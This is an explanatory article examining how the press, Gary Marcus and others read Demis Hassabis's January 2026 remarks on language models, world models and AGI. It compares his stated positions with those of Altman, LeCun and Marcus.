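# Reactions to Demis Hassabis's January 2026 remarks on language models and world models

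## What Hassabis said in January 2026

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told the business broadcaster CNBC that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lack an understanding of the physical world, which artificial intelligence will need to have the full range of human abilities. Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory and builds such models itself, so the remark attracted attention. The Times of India and the French site Developpez.com presented it as an attack on the strategy of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, presented it as agreement that they are a dead end. Hassabis rejected the "dead end" description in two other long interviews he gave within about a week.

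Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and holds a Nobel Prize. DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. In August 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that he was stepping down as chief executive. According to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026), he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

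A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer, reason and act. A foundation model is any large model trained on broad data, often images and video as well as text, that serves as the base for many applications. Google's Gemini takes in images and video, so "foundation model" is the more accurate label for it, but people in the field, including Hassabis, use the two terms loosely. Scaling means improving models with more computation, data and parameters while keeping largely the same methods. In the broadest sense, a world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict how some part of the world will change, including after its own actions. Researchers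 also use the term in several narrower senses.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define, and Hassabis sets a high bar for it. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) asked him whether the term was under-defined. Hassabis answered that an AGI must have all the cognitive abilities that people have, stressing "all". These include inventing a theory on the order of general relativity, or a new genre of art as Picasso or Mozart might, and having the bodily control of an elite athlete. Kantrowitz objected that this sounded more like superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed because individual people have come up with such theories, which shows that a human brain can do it. He reserves "superintelligence" for feats beyond any brain, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions. His reply only partly answers the objection, because no one person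 has had all these talents, and a single system that had them would outdo anyone who has ever lived.

Benjamin Larsen, who leads work on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, gave a less demanding working definition of AGI on the Forum's podcast. It requires only human-like cognitive performance in a range of digital settings, so a system could meet it without ever handling a physical object. Hassabis's definition includes sport and robotics, so it comes close to requiring some grasp of the physical world. Someone who prefers the digital definition can accept everything Hassabis says about physics and still think AGI is nearer than he does.

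### The CNBC interview

The interview was the first episode of a new CNBC podcast, The Tech Download, released on 15 January. The hosts, Arjun Kharpal and Steve Kovach, spoke to Hassabis in London. The 53-minute episode also covered Google's finances, Chinese competitors, chips and drug discovery, and the limits of language models seem to have taken up a modest share of it. CNBC's news story the next day, *China just 'months' behind U.S. AI models, Google DeepMind CEO says* (2026), which survives in a copy at Torre News, led with his estimate of how far Chinese companies trail American ones.

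*Demis Hassabis* (2026), on the interview-summary site Stellar Moments, reports that he argued roughly as follows. Today's LLMs are strong at language and reasoning but have little understanding of the physical world. He said the next step is a world model, meaning a system that captures physics well enough to plan and act in physical surroundings. He saw Google's video generator, Veo, as a stepping stone. Engineers train it on millions of hours of video, and it learns to reproduce regularities that nobody programmed into it, such as objects falling, liquids flowing and light behaving consistently. But Hassabis thought video generation was not enough, because a clip only has to look right. A robot about to lift a glass or a scientist simulating an experiment needs accurate predictions, and the robot also needs them before it moves. So he wanted world models that are efficient as well as accurate.

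A month earlier, Hassabis had discussed the limits of learning from text with the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast. According to TeamDay's *Demis Hassabis*, a summary of that conversation, he said that "language is richer than we thought", meaning that LLMs learn more about the world from text than linguists had expected. But text does not supply spatial dynamics, intuitive physics or the experience of sensing and moving with a body. On this account, much of the problem lies in the training data. People rarely write down how a wet glass slips through the fingers, because every reader already knows. The gap is real, but a model of the present kind might be able to fill it by learning from enough video.

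Hassabis told CNBC that AGI was five to ten years away. His remarks on world models and LLMs got much less attention. The Tech Download's (2026) description of the episode, *How DeepMind Plans to Reach AGI Safely*, lists "why world models will likely converge with today's LLMs" among his topics. If the two converge, LLMs will be part of the result, which someone who thought they were a wrong turn would have no reason to expect.

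All of this comes second-hand. Stellar Moments quotes Hassabis word for word at length on the industrial revolution, investment bubbles and China, but his remarks on what LLMs lack are only paraphrased, and the paraphrases don't quite agree. Stellar Moments says he credited LLMs with reasoning, while CNBC's description of the podcast lists reasoning first among the things current models lack. He may well have said both, since a model can do well on one kind of reasoning and badly on another.

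*DeepMind CEO Challenges OpenAI's Strategy* (2026), an article on the site Creati.ai, is a less reliable account of the interview, which it dates to 19 January, four days late. It attributes to Hassabis the line that LLMs "don't really know why A leads to B" and the view that scaling has hit a "fundamental wall" in scientific invention. Neither phrase is in CNBC's description or Stellar Moments' summary, and the second is hard to reconcile with what he told Kantrowitz about a week later, that there was "plenty of headroom" in techniques the field already had. CNBC's interview is good evidence for the gist of his view, but the two Davos interviews are much better evidence for his exact position on whether LLMs are enough.

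### Bloomberg, at Davos

AI dominated many of the discussions at the World Economic Forum's 2026 annual meeting in Davos, a Swiss ski resort. Fortune (2026) reported that speakers clearly disagreed about how close current models had come to human intelligence. On 20 January, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), Hassabis spoke with Emily Chang of Bloomberg for 26 minutes. She cited the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that LLMs and transformers (the network design LLMs are built on) will not reach AGI on their own, and asked what everyone was doing if they are dead ends.

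Hassabis separated the two claims in that question. He called the claim that LLMs are dead ends "clearly wrong". His first reason, that they are already so useful, isn't a good one, because plenty of useful inventions contribute nothing to AGI. He then gave a better reason, which is really a forecast. He said LLMs will be "a massively important component" of the final system, and the only question in his mind was whether they would be the only component.

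Hassabis was much closer to LeCun on whether LLMs alone would be enough for AGI. He called it an empirical question and gave even odds that scaling up existing methods, with some tweaks, would be enough. If it wasn't, he could imagine that AGI would take one or two more breakthroughs, perhaps a few more, but fewer than five. His first example was world models, which he acknowledged LeCun talks about too. Google DeepMind's own world model, Genie, generates interactive three-dimensional environments, and Hassabis said he works on it directly.

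Scaling is worth doing whether or not it is enough, because a company that scales will either get to AGI or build a large part of what it needs. The search for new methods is also worth doing, given a fifty-fifty chance that scaling won't be enough. Hassabis said that his company was pushing both as hard as possible. When Chang brought up Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had said that the field was back in an age of research, Hassabis replied that DeepMind had never left it.

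This view is also convenient for Hassabis. Google sells products built on LLMs, and he says it has the deepest research bench in the industry, so it would benefit from a future in which both LLMs and new inventions matter. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to judge his odds by the arguments behind them, and he gave Chang few arguments for fifty-fifty over, say, thirty-seventy.

His dates need similar caution. He confirmed to Chang that he still saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and in a joint session at the World Economic Forum the same week he stood by much the same estimate, "by the end of the decade". But he told CNBC and Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away. Counted from January 2026, that means 2031 to 2036, a range that begins after the date by which he gave AGI a 50% chance. Presumably he means both figures loosely.

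### Big Technology, the same week

The fullest record of Hassabis's views in January 2026 is his interview with Kantrowitz, who runs the newsletter and podcast Big Technology. Kantrowitz recorded it in front of an audience at Davos. Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis: One or Two Breakthroughs Away from AGI* (2026) dates the podcast to 23 January, and Kantrowitz published a lightly edited transcript six days later.

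Early on, Kantrowitz put a sceptic's complaint to Hassabis: companies have added many tricks to LLMs, so that a model can search the web but won't remember what it learned there. He asked whether this was a limit of the whole approach. Hassabis said that either scaling up existing ideas will be enough or AGI needs one or two more big innovations, and "if you were to push me, I would be in the latter camp". He had no doubt that in either case large foundation models will be "the key component of the final AGI systems", and he named LeCun as someone he disagreed with on this. He said the remaining question was "are they a key component or the only component?"

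Hassabis gave slightly different estimates in the two interviews of the chance that scaling is enough. He told Chang it was one half, and a few days later he told Kantrowitz it was below one half, without giving a number. In both interviews he treated it as certain that foundation models would play an important part.

The shift does not deserve much weight. Hassabis told Chang that scaling "with some tweaks" might be enough, and he told Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation". The line between a tweak and a breakthrough is unclear, and someone who draws it slightly differently can go from fifty-fifty to a mild lean without changing any other view. His change of terms matters a bit more. He was talking to Chang about LLMs, but with Kantrowitz he was sure of "large foundation models", a category that already includes systems trained on video. The prediction about foundation models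 is safer because it would come true even if the text-trained part of the final system turned out to be fairly minor.

Hassabis also suggested what the other components might look like. Kantrowitz asked whether a system with a lot of hand-written machinery could count as AGI, and Hassabis said he was very interested in hybrid systems, which some people call neurosymbolic and which combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or search. His standard example is AlphaGo, which pairs neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that samples possible continuations of a game and spends more effort on the promising ones. A newer example is AlphaEvolve, in which his company combines LLMs with evolutionary methods to find new knowledge. In both, the learned network remains central but works alongside another method, which is roughly how he pictures AGI if scaling falls short.

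### The abilities he thought were missing

Hassabis spoke of one or two breakthroughs but named more than two missing abilities. Both statements can be true if a single breakthrough would supply several of those abilities.

Continual learning came up in all three interviews, and again in February at a summit in India, where Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that Hassabis named it alongside long-term planning and consistency. Continual learning would keep changing a model after its release, whereas current models stay fixed once training ends. Kantrowitz called the present state "goldfish brain", and Hassabis agreed that nobody had yet solved the problem. Google had just released Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's own data, but he called it baby steps. He wanted something deeper than placing the data in the context window, the material a model can take into account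 at one time, because that leaves the model itself unchanged. He saw a clue in AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero, game-playing programs his laboratory had built to learn from scratch. AlphaGo Zero also kept learning on top of what it already knew. Games are far tidier than the real world, though, and he didn't claim to know that the technique would carry over.

On the related subject of memory, Hassabis first asked for longer context windows, then corrected himself and said more efficient ones would be better, because the brain keeps what is important and discards the rest.

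He stressed to Chang that a general system should be consistent. Current systems have what he calls jagged intelligence, meaning they are very good at some things and poor at others. This matters when someone wants to hand over a whole job, because an agent that can do 95% of a task still needs a person to watch over it and do the other 5%. For this reason he expected AI to replace entry-level office workers much more slowly than Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, had predicted.

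Hassabis was most emphatic about scientific creativity. He told Kantrowitz that the systems of January 2026 were "nowhere near" coming up with a breakthrough conjecture, however many of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős they might solve. At the World Economic Forum session with Amodei, he explained why progress had been so uneven. Coding and mathematics are easier to automate partly because a person or a program can check the output, whereas in chemistry or physics someone may have to run a time-consuming experiment to find out whether an answer is correct. He considered finding the right question harder still, and again spoke of "one or two missing ingredients".

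Hassabis gave world models different weight at different points. He listed them for Chang next to continual learning, as one possible breakthrough among several. He left them out of his first list for Kantrowitz, asking instead for better long-term reasoning and planning. He called them essential only later, when Kantrowitz asked why he had once named an image generator as a step towards AGI. His reason was planning, which means choosing actions by their likely consequences and so requires some way to predict them. Longer plans require predictions that reach further ahead. People do this without much effort, as when someone spends four years on a degree to have a better job in ten. A robot would need to do it on a smaller scale, simulating many possible trajectories from its current position before choosing one. Hassabis planned to bring all of this together in one model, Gemini, which has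 handled images and video from the beginning. This fits CNBC's line about convergence.

Hassabis wants a world model so that AI can plan in the real world. It would do less for the other abilities on his list, so by his own account even a perfect model of physics would not be enough for AGI. A simulator that engineers train once and then freeze is as static as any LLM, so it would not provide continual learning. It might help a scientist test a hypothesis cheaply, but it's not obvious how it would help anyone think of one.

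## The press reading: a rebuke of Sam Altman

The Times of India, one of India's largest newspapers, turned the CNBC interview into a story about OpenAI. TelecomLive, an Indian telecoms site, reposted the story's headline and opening as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis may have just dropped ‘bombshell’*. The newspaper presented the remarks as a "bombshell" for Sam Altman and said Hassabis had told the AI world that ChatGPT's path to superintelligence "might be a dead end", because LLMs lack "a world model" and so cannot achieve true scientific breakthroughs. The writer called this "a direct shot at Sam Altman's scaling strategy" and added that, in Hassabis's view, OpenAI's bet of billions on bigger and faster LLMs faces a fundamental limit.

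### Whose words these were

In that opening, the writer put only "a world model" in quotation marks. "Direct shot" is plainly the writer's own judgment. The writer attributes the views behind "dead end" and "fundamental wall" to Hassabis, but the wording is the writer's, and both phrases fit badly with what Hassabis said elsewhere that month.

Hassabis told Bloomberg that the "dead end" claim was clearly wrong. That interview took place five days after CNBC released its podcast, so a journalist writing in between could not have known about it. But CNBC's description of the episode, which included a line about world models converging with today's LLMs, was available from the start.

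The newspaper's opening also changed what Hassabis said in two places. It referred to "superintelligence", but his forecast to CNBC was for AGI, and he uses "superintelligence" for something well beyond that. It also joined two of his complaints with a "because". He did doubt that current models could make a scientific breakthrough, but in the interviews whose wording survives, he wanted world models mainly for planning.

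The wording spread within days. *DeepMind CEO Challenges OpenAI's Strategy*, the Creati.ai article of 19 January, puts "fundamental wall" in quotation marks, which makes a paraphrase look like something Hassabis said. On 20 January, Developpez.com ran an article in French whose headline and opening closely match the Times of India's, though one French site doesn't show how the French press took the interview. Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis becomes the latest* cites the Times of India as the source for the news. However many there are, articles that share their phrases this closely are weak evidence of what Hassabis meant, because they aren't independent interpretations of the podcast.

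Creati.ai went furthest in making the interview a contest between companies. Its article has a table that compares LLMs with world models as if they were rival products. The LLMs listed are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Meta's Llama 3. Google's Gemini belongs there as much as the others do, and including it would make it hard to tell the story as Google against language models. The examples of world models all come from Google DeepMind, and they include AlphaFold, which does not predict how anything changes over time.

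Stellar Moments' summary of the CNBC interview contains no criticism of Altman. Hassabis said he didn't worry about an investment bubble, since his job was to make sure Google could win either way. The hosts then added that a downturn could threaten the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on raising new funds, while Google could pay for AI out of its other businesses. The summary may have left out a sharper remark by Hassabis, but its writer was especially interested in what he said about competitors and would probably have noticed direct criticism of the best known of them.

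### What a scaling strategy is

A company with a scaling strategy puts most of its money into scaling because it expects this to produce better models. That expectation is based on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as researchers add computation, data and parameters in the right proportions. The curve is regular enough that a laboratory can estimate how well a large model will predict text before training it.

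Altman summarized the idea in a February 2025 blog post, writing that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal gain in intelligence therefore requires multiplying those resources. If going from one unit of computation to ten produces a certain improvement, getting the same improvement again takes a hundred units, and then a thousand. Altman argued that the economic value of each gain grows even faster than the spending. If he is right, it makes sense for OpenAI to spend the very large sums it wants to.

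A company could adopt this strategy because it believes scaling alone will produce AGI, or only because it expects scaling to keep producing better models. Hassabis doubted the first belief and shared the second.

So the "direct shot" reading depends on what OpenAI believes, and Altman has been bolder in public about dates than about methods. In the February post he wrote that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view". Fortune (2025) contrasted that line with LeCun's view that nobody would reach human-level AI just by scaling up LLMs. By January 2026, Fortune reported, Altman was saying that the field had already begun to slip past AGI towards superintelligence. He presumably thinks, then, that no great discovery is still missing, but it doesn't follow that he attributes the progress to size alone.

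"Making LLMs bigger and faster" describes a good part of what OpenAI spends its money on, but it leaves out the work that most resembles Google's plans. Altman's rule covers the resources used to run a model as well as those used to train it, and OpenAI's reasoning models, introduced in 2024, use extra computation to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI taught them to do so with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and a program rewards good results, so the method changed as well as the scale. The same year, OpenAI presented its video generator, Sora, as a step towards simulating the physical world, which is close to what Hassabis hopes for from Veo.

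### Google scales too

Google has a scaling strategy of its own, and Hassabis ran much of it. Until 2023 the company had two leading AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. ChatGPT's success prompted Google to merge them. Fortune (2026) quoted Hassabis's explanation that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Google was planning an unprecedented expansion of its data centres. Hassabis said in that article that the company has to divide its computing power between training new models and serving users of existing ones.

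He also defended scaling, which Google is pursuing at full speed, on technical grounds. In the part of the Kantrowitz interview that CMSWire carried, he responded to the worry that laboratories have already used all the available data. "You can wring more juice out of the existing architectures and data", he said, and he saw gains from initial training on a mass of data, from later training, and from letting the model think longer before it answers. He made a similar case to the investor Harry Stebbings, in an interview that Versolexis transcribed, and denied that scaling had reached a plateau.

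Hassabis told Axios in May 2026 that AGI could arrive in four years or even sooner. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributes this to his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. Hassabis pointed to agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, as something already happening. OpenAI had done so much to set the industry's path that he would hardly describe it as the right one if he thought OpenAI had taken a wrong turn.

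Hassabis and Altman did disagree in January, but more narrowly than the Times of India suggested. Hassabis leaned towards thinking AGI needed at least one more big idea, while Altman talked as if it had nearly been achieved. They differed partly over the meaning of the term, since few would say that any system of January 2026 came close to meeting Hassabis's definition of AGI. Under a less demanding definition, he might have agreed with Altman about much of what the models could do, but he would still have objected to calling it AGI, as he did that week.

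### Where Hassabis did criticise Altman

The German technology site heise online wrote in *Google DeepMind CEO* that Hassabis did not spare OpenAI or Altman in the Kantrowitz interview, and that he warned against AGI becoming a marketing term. The criticism is serious because a company that can choose its own definition of AGI can announce it whenever that suits the company, to customers and investors who will take the word to mean much more.

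He was milder about advertising. The week before Davos, OpenAI had announced that it would soon begin testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026), Hassabis said he was "a little bit surprised" at the speed and that there were no plans for advertisements in Gemini. According to Storyboard18, he accepted that advertising had paid for much of the consumer internet, but thought an assistant was different because it should work in its user's best interests. Someone who asks an assistant to choose a hotel wants the best hotel, and will trust the assistant less on learning that one of the hotels has paid to advertise.

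This argument is odd coming from Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, though Google was in a financial position to make it. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis said his company felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions". OpenAI, by contrast, was projecting a loss of $14 billion for the year.

Hassabis had made his bluntest remark four months earlier. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman said that using it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". The next month Hassabis called talk of PhD-level intelligence "nonsense", which Futurism read as a criticism of OpenAI. In a longer quotation in Analytics India Magazine, Hassabis said that the models have some abilities at that level, but that a general intelligence would have all its abilities at that level. He said chatbots still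 make mistakes in high-school maths or simple counting when a question is worded a certain way, and that they still lack continual learning and intuitive reasoning, among other things.

This is the best evidence for the press reading, because Hassabis was answering a claim of Altman's with much the same objections he would raise in January. But he was objecting to how OpenAI described its model. Scaling might well fix mistakes in counting, and he did not rule that out in his answer.

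The remarks on marketing and advertising have even less to do with scaling. Together, the three remarks show that Hassabis thought OpenAI oversold its products and was willing to say so in public. Readers who noticed some hostility in January were right. But his bluntness also makes it less likely that his remark about physics on CNBC was a coded attack, since someone willing to call a rival's slogan nonsense on stage doesn't need to hide his criticism of that rival.

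### New Delhi, February 2026

The Times of India used the same frame a month later. Hassabis gave a keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 18 February, according to Gaurav (2026). Asked whether current systems matched human intelligence, he said "I don't think we are there yet" and named three gaps: continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. The newspaper's report, *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabis shares three reasons*, presented these as reasons why Altman's "ultimate goal" for OpenAI "cannot be realised".

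The report does not support its headline. The headline leaves out a qualification in the report's second sentence, which says the three limits will keep Altman from reaching AGI "in the near future". Further down, the report cites a 2025 interview in which Hassabis said he expected true AGI within five to ten years, so he expects somebody to reach the goal that "cannot be realised" within about a decade. None of the Hassabis quotations in the report mention Altman. The newspaper brought him in separately, with a quotation about superintelligent tools speeding up scientific discovery. Altman was also on the summit's list of speakers, which may be why an editor paired the two.

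NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* covered the same remarks as a judgement on the whole field, including both Gemini and ChatGPT. This reading is better, because Hassabis's example of inconsistency described a fault in his own company's work at least as much as in anyone else's. He said that today's systems can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and still get elementary maths wrong. A version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, as had a model from OpenAI.

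Google DeepMind also wants to build AGI, and its models are just as frozen after training as OpenAI's. By the newspaper's logic, Hassabis had given three reasons why he cannot achieve his own goal. Nobody would read the speech that way, because a list of unsolved problems from someone who is working on them is a research plan, for OpenAI as well as for DeepMind.

His view of LLMs had not hardened since Davos either. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*, he still expected foundation models to be a critical component of AGI and was still unsure whether they would be enough.

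Some of Hassabis's remarks were about OpenAI, and the Times of India had to stretch these less to present them as a rebuke. Its article *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT ‘launch’ in November 2022* reports a conversation with the video journalist Cleo Abram, in which he said that ChatGPT's success had set off a "ferocious commercial pressure race" and that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer. He was still gentler than the headline, which used the word "dangerous". He said that every major laboratory had a comparable system at the time and that nobody, including OpenAI, had been ready for what followed.

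Hassabis made the same argument about the physical world in June, at the advertising industry's festival in Cannes. According to *Ninety per cent of modern AI's breakthroughs come from us!* (2026, in Chinese), an article on the Chinese news portal Ifeng, he doubted that a model could reach AGI by improving itself on text and code alone, because intelligence has to understand the physical world. The article's example is Mythos, an Anthropic model. The argument applies to other competitors too, so it was probably never about Altman in particular.

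### A rival's interest

Hassabis does gain if people believe the argument. Google owns YouTube, the largest collection of video that any AI company has. In the September 2025 interview, which The Singju Post transcribed, he showed off Genie and said it was "reverse engineering intuitive physics" from many millions of videos, some of them from YouTube. Google's data gives it a very large advantage over OpenAI or Anthropic if AGI has to learn from video, but little advantage if text and code are enough. He was also competing with companies that had less money, and investors had to decide which laboratory would last.

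Hassabis's interest doesn't settle the question, because whether AGI needs a model of the physical world depends on what AI systems can and cannot do, not on whether Google owns YouTube. Altman has an interest too. Fortune pointed out that predictions of imminent AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware. Dismissing every claim that suits the person making it would mean ignoring both men and nearly everyone else who runs a leading laboratory.

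A better test of bias is whether Hassabis's argument changed as Google's fortunes did. In December 2025, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), advances in Gemini had prompted a "code red" at OpenAI. By August 2026, Google was in trouble. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, that several top researchers had left for competitors, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models in the meantime.

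Hassabis named intuitive reasoning as a gap in September 2025, before that lead. He called for an understanding of the physical world in January, during the lead, and again in June, the same week Google's shares fell almost 7% over the departure of two of its best-known scientists. So he evidently did not invent the argument to excuse a bad quarter. A more lasting bias is harder to rule out, since Google owned YouTube the whole time.

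## Gary Marcus's reading and the phrase "dead end"

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and the founder of a machine-learning company that Uber bought, took the Times of India's story as a scientific concession. In 2023 he sat beside Altman at a US Senate hearing, where both urged politicians to consider regulating AI. Two years later, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Altman had abandoned his calls for caution, while Marcus still thought generative AI was too flawed to be transformative. In a Fortune essay, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus wrote that about half a trillion dollars had gone into a premise he had long thought unlikely to succeed, and that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI.

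Marcus published his post about Hassabis on 22 January. It is little more than a headline, which begins with "Breaking" and presents Hassabis as "the latest to say that ChatGPT is a dead-end" and that the field must turn its focus to world models. Below the headline, Marcus cited the Times of India and linked to two of his earlier works, an essay on world models and the 2020 paper *The Next Decade in AI*. In the paper, he argued that the limits of statistical models are a reason to build neurosymbolic AI and world models.

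Marcus cited the newspaper rather than the interview and gave no argument of his own for reading Hassabis this way, so his post adds no evidence about what Hassabis meant. He posted it two days after Hassabis told Bloomberg that the "dead end" claim was clearly wrong. The second half of the headline is more accurate, since Hassabis did want more work on world models, though alongside scaling.

One reader commented that "breaking" was a bit much, because DeepMind had been on Marcus's side since before OpenAI existed. Hassabis had indeed been listing gaps in the models for some time, so his January remarks were not a change of mind. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him in an earlier interview as saying that models lacked reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning (planning at several levels of detail). But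 DeepMind's history only partly fits the reader's claim. Another commenter pointed out that the company had started with a "model-free" approach to Atari games, in which a program learns which moves earn points without learning to predict what the game will do next.

Another reader asked why so much of DeepMind was working on Gemini if it had agreed with Marcus all along. Someone replied that DeepMind has to keep Google competitive. That may be part of the reason, but the question assumes Hassabis thinks LLMs are a dead end. He thinks large foundation models will be a key part of AGI, which also gives him a scientific reason to build them.

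### Four claims about language models

Someone who calls LLMs a dead end might mean that they are useless, or that they will form no important part of AGI. Or the person might mean only that AGI needs something else as well as LLMs, or that scaling today's methods won't get there without new ideas. Hassabis, Marcus, LeCun and Altman have taken roughly these positions:

| Claim | Hassabis | Marcus | LeCun | Altman |
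|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs are useless | No | No | No, except for raw sensor data | No |
| LLMs will form no important part of AGI | No | Leaves it open | Close to yes | No |
| AGI needs LLMs and something else too | Close to yes | Agrees only about "something else" | Agrees only about "something else" | Close to yes, but expects no big discovery |
| Scaling today's methods alone won't reach AGI | Leans yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a mild form |

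The weaker claims don't imply the stronger ones. An engine can't move a car without wheels, but that doesn't make engines a dead end.

All four men think LLMs are useful. Hassabis gave this as his first reason for rejecting "dead end", and Altman has compared using one to talking to an expert with a doctorate. LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that there is a market for today's models, and treated their chances of reaching human-level intelligence as a separate question. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he considers them superhuman at translation and some coding. When he called them "completely useless", in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he was talking about video and signals from industrial sensors.

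In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus repeated his view that LLMs will have uses for at least the next decade. By November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, he was mostly criticizing their economics. He wrote that training costs were still rising, that profits remained elusive, and that the models might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions that companies were investing. Even if he is right, LLMs could lose money for their makers and still become an important part of AGI.

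Hassabis and LeCun disagree about whether LLMs will matter to AGI. Hassabis told Bloomberg that they would be "a massively important component". LeCun says there is no path to human-level intelligence through them, and Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports that he advises researchers not to work on them. He could still expect the finished system to use an LLM for language. But he comes closest of the four to the strong claim, and journalists have had good reason to associate "dead end" with him. Storyboard18 reported that he had told the Financial Times that LLMs were a dead end for superintelligence. The New York Times put "Dead End" in the headline of its interview with him, which NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry Is Heading Toward a* (2026) dates to 26 January.

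Altman agrees with Hassabis here. In a Forbes profile quoted in TechYes' *Sam altman kinda sorta almost declares agi*, he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this statement "spiritual", not literal. Even as a spiritual statement, it makes little sense unless LLMs, OpenAI's main product, are a large part of AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was blunter. In The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*, he said the company had definitively answered whether its GPT models, the LLMs behind ChatGPT, would lead to AGI: "it is going to go to AGI". By then OpenAI had shut down Sora, its video generator, and reduced its world-model research to a smaller programme for robotics. Brockman attributed this to timing and limited computing power, and conceded that it was a bet.

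The four agree more closely on whether current AI is missing anything. LeCun said of reaching human-level AI just by scaling up LLMs, "This is just not going to happen." Marcus told the physicist Brian Greene at a World Science Festival event that more data was obviously "not enough" to get to AGI. Hassabis also leaned toward thinking that scaling would not be enough, but gave it nearly even odds. Altman, while backing away from his Forbes remark, said that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but probably no big one. The Independent reported that he expected the next big breakthrough to come when AI systems gain "infinite, perfect memory", and memory is also on Hassabis's list.

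Hassabis calls for one or two big breakthroughs, and Altman calls for many medium-sized ones. Nobody has defined the difference between a big breakthrough and a medium-sized one, so the two may really disagree or may just be counting differently.

The claim that AGI needs LLMs and something else is closest to Hassabis's view, though "needs" is slightly stronger than anything he said. He predicted that foundation models would be a key component of AGI, which doesn't rule out building it without them.

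### A second headline, in March

In March 2026, Marcus treated Altman much as he had treated Hassabis. He announced in the headline of *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that Altman had given up on reaching AGI by scaling alone. The remark he quoted, which Altman made to a room of students according to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, is milder. Altman bet that there was another architecture to find that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, an older type of network. He didn't say in that passage that AGI depended on finding it, and he could expect a better architecture while still thinking the current one would lead to AGI.

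The stronger version spread anyway. On 16 March 2026, the newsletter AI the News That's Fit to Prompt said in *Sam Altman Concedes Scaling Alone Won't Reach AGI* that Altman had reversed his position.

The same post describes Hassabis much more accurately. In a list of people who had lost faith in pure scaling, Marcus wrote that Hassabis was "no longer on board either". This is roughly right, although "no longer" implies that Hassabis once was on board, which he would dispute, since he told Bloomberg that DeepMind had never left the age of research. But doubting that scaling is enough is very different from thinking LLMs are a dead end, and Marcus's January headline would have been defensible if it had made only the first claim.

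### Does Marcus want to replace language models?

In his own writing, Marcus calls for hybrids in which neural networks recognise patterns and classical AI techniques help with reasoning and planning. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls neurosymbolic AI a "broad church" and argues that it is the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning. Marcus's critics, and some of his admirers, assume he holds a less moderate position, that he wants to get rid of LLMs. The description of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's podcast *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* attributes to him the belief that AGI requires us to "ditch LLMs and go back to the drawing board".

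Marcus was even enthusiastic about one product built on an LLM, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, whose source code leaked in 2026. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he gave Claude Code that title because of a 3,167-line file he saw in the leak. The file was at the centre of the program and consisted largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points nested up to twelve levels deep. He took this as proof that Anthropic had quietly adopted the combination of neural networks and symbolic methods he had recommended throughout his career. In May, Marcus (2026) wrote on social media that he saw the trend as "absolute vindication" and that neurosymbolic tools "have to be part of the solution".

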